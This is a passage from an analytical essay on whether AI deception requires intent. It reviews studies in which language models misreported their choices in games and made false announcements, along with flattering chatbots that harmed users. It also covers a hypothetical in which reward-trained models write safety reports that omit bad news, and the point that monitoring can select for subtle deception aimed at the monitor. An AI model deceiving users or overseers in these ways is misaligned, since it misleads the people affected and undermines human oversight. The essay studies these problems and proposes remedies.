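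The researchers count every mismatch between announcement and action as a lie. This definition is too broad, because an agent that announces an attack and gives up when it sees its target building an army has changed its mind. Even a deliberate mismatch is functional deception only if neighbours respond to the announcement in a way that helps the announcer, and the study didn't measure this. Agents promised peace and then attacked, the clearest kind of betrayal, in only 0.4% to 2% of announcements. The main effect of permission to lie was to double the share of announcements in which an agent named one target and attacked another, from 17% to 34%. The agents' instructions never changed, so the study also has no selection or learning that could bear on the first premise.

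Taylor and Bergen (2025), in *When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?*, have the best controls of the three. They had 18 models play simple games in which the model chose option A or B, sent the other player a message, and then waited for that player to choose. They compared games where a false message could help the model with games where it couldn't, using 144 trials per condition:

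| Comparison | Models that misrepresented their choice significantly more |
|---|---|
| Opposed interests, against a game where every payoff is zero | 11 of 18 |
| Message sent before the other player chooses, against after | 11 of 18 |
| Opposed interests, against a game where both can do best together | 4 of 18 |

Many of the models misreported more often when it could benefit them, although the instructions never mentioned lying. The game with opposed interests is essentially Vieira and Fontanari's coin game. The highest rate of false messages was about 50%, and at that rate a skeptical receiver learns nothing from a message. Taylor and Bergen assume a trusting receiver and leave it to future work to test whether the messages would fool people.

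In 244 trials of the cooperative game, models announced the risky option that is best for both players but then took the safe one. They did the reverse in 66 trials. A model that takes the safe option scores the same whatever its partner does, so it gains nothing from the false message. Under a definition that requires the sender to benefit, this isn't deception, even though a partner who believes the message is worse off.

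Models that did better on reasoning tests generally adjusted their messages more to the payoffs. They could be inferring when lying helps, or reproducing strategies from texts about similar games. Taylor and Bergen draw no conclusion about intention from these results.

### Harm without a plan

The third premise is hard to deny in individual cases. Someone who ignores a symptom because a chatbot agreed that it was nothing is no better off if the chatbot didn't intend to deceive them. *The Company You Keep* (2026) cites studies in which flattering systems made people less willing to resolve conflicts, left more of their misconceptions uncorrected and inflated their opinions of themselves. *Position* describes reports of users who grew frightened or unsure about what was happening to them while the assistant kept affirming their interpretation. These reports are weaker evidence than the studies,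 because a person might have become deluded without the chatbot.

Unintended deception and ordinary mistakes both harm people, but distinguishing them is useful because further training affects them differently. A model that gives a wrong date because it was trained on too little history should improve with more data, but if it gives a wrong answer because raters like it, more training on the same ratings will make that answer more common.

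This also helps with the worry that a broad definition makes it unclear what detectors must find. In the survey *AI Deception*, Chen and colleagues distinguish deception from "bullshit", which other writers use to mean output produced with no regard for the truth. Chen and colleagues count such output as deception only if the false beliefs it causes reliably benefit the system. They recommend better data and calibration to fix mere errors, but adversarial tests, causal analysis and governance to address deception. A functional definition therefore helps in choosing a remedy.

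A definition of deception that doesn't require intent puts flattery and scheming in one category. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda object to this and ask for detectors that can tell habits from plans. Different names would also help. *Complacent, Not Sycophantic* (2026) proposes replacing the word "sycophantic" for flattering models, which does suggest a flatterer who wants something. Researchers could report separately whether training rewarded a false signal and whether there is evidence that the model planned it.

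The more serious objection is that the conclusion depends on what "safety" means. The argument works if safety includes preventing everyday harm to users. If it means preventing AI systems from escaping human control, the argument needs another step, because the worst scenarios usually involve a system that plans, and a flattering chatbot isn't trying to avoid being shut down.

The missing step might be that the people who oversee AI systems are receivers too. Suppose a company has a model write safety reports about its own successor, and managers rate reassuring reports more highly. Training on those ratings would favour reports that leave out bad news, and the company could release a dangerous system without any model having planned it. This seems plausible, but a habit learned from rewards should be most reliable in situations like those in training. A system that planned its deception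 could mislead overseers in new ways when circumstances changed, and would be much harder to catch by looking for patterns in past errors. Unintended deception could therefore make a disaster more likely, but the studies here don't show it causing one.

### What to do about it

If training rewards misleading people, the obvious remedy is to stop rewarding it, for instance by having raters check more answers, as with the chatbot's invented references. Suppose a pleasing falsehood wins 60% of unchecked comparisons. If raters reject every falsehood they find, training makes it rarer once they check more than one comparison in six.

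However, checks that feed into training can select for subtle falsehoods. Suppose half of the falsehoods are too subtle for raters to catch even when they check. Those still win 60% of comparisons, so they keep spreading while the crude ones disappear. Chen and colleagues warn that monitoring can encourage deception aimed at the monitor. Developers can keep some checks out of training and use them only to measure how often the model misleads people, though they will be tempted to train on what those checks find. Chen and colleagues also suggest supervising how a model reaches an answer, so that the reward depends less on the impression the answer makes.

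Giving receivers better information has had mixed results. Bhandary and colleagues showed some of their agents how truthful each neighbour had been. Mismatched announcements were about as common as before, but broken promises of peace became rarer and the shared resources lasted better. Appealing to the model directly is easier but less dependable. When Taylor and Bergen added a reminder that lying is morally wrong, 8 of the 18 models misrepresented their choices significantly less often. GPT-4 stopped completely, while Llama 3 70B continued at a fairly high rate.

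Researchers who worry mainly about planning want to know what a system is aiming for. They can test it in situations where misleading people would serve a suspected aim but would not have been rewarded in training, or look for signs of deception in its internal activity. Asking the system is less promising. When Ying and colleagues had agents assess their own statements, most agents identified all of their deceptive ones. The exceptions were Gemini and Qwen agents that had been guided towards deception, which missed about 30%, so self-reports were least reliable for the most deceptive agents.

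Some precautions don't require knowing why a system misleads people. Chen and colleagues recommend giving a system only the tools it needs and adding safety checks before high-risk actions. These limit the damage if an overseer believes a false report, whether the system planned to deceive or learned to report good news because people rated it highly.
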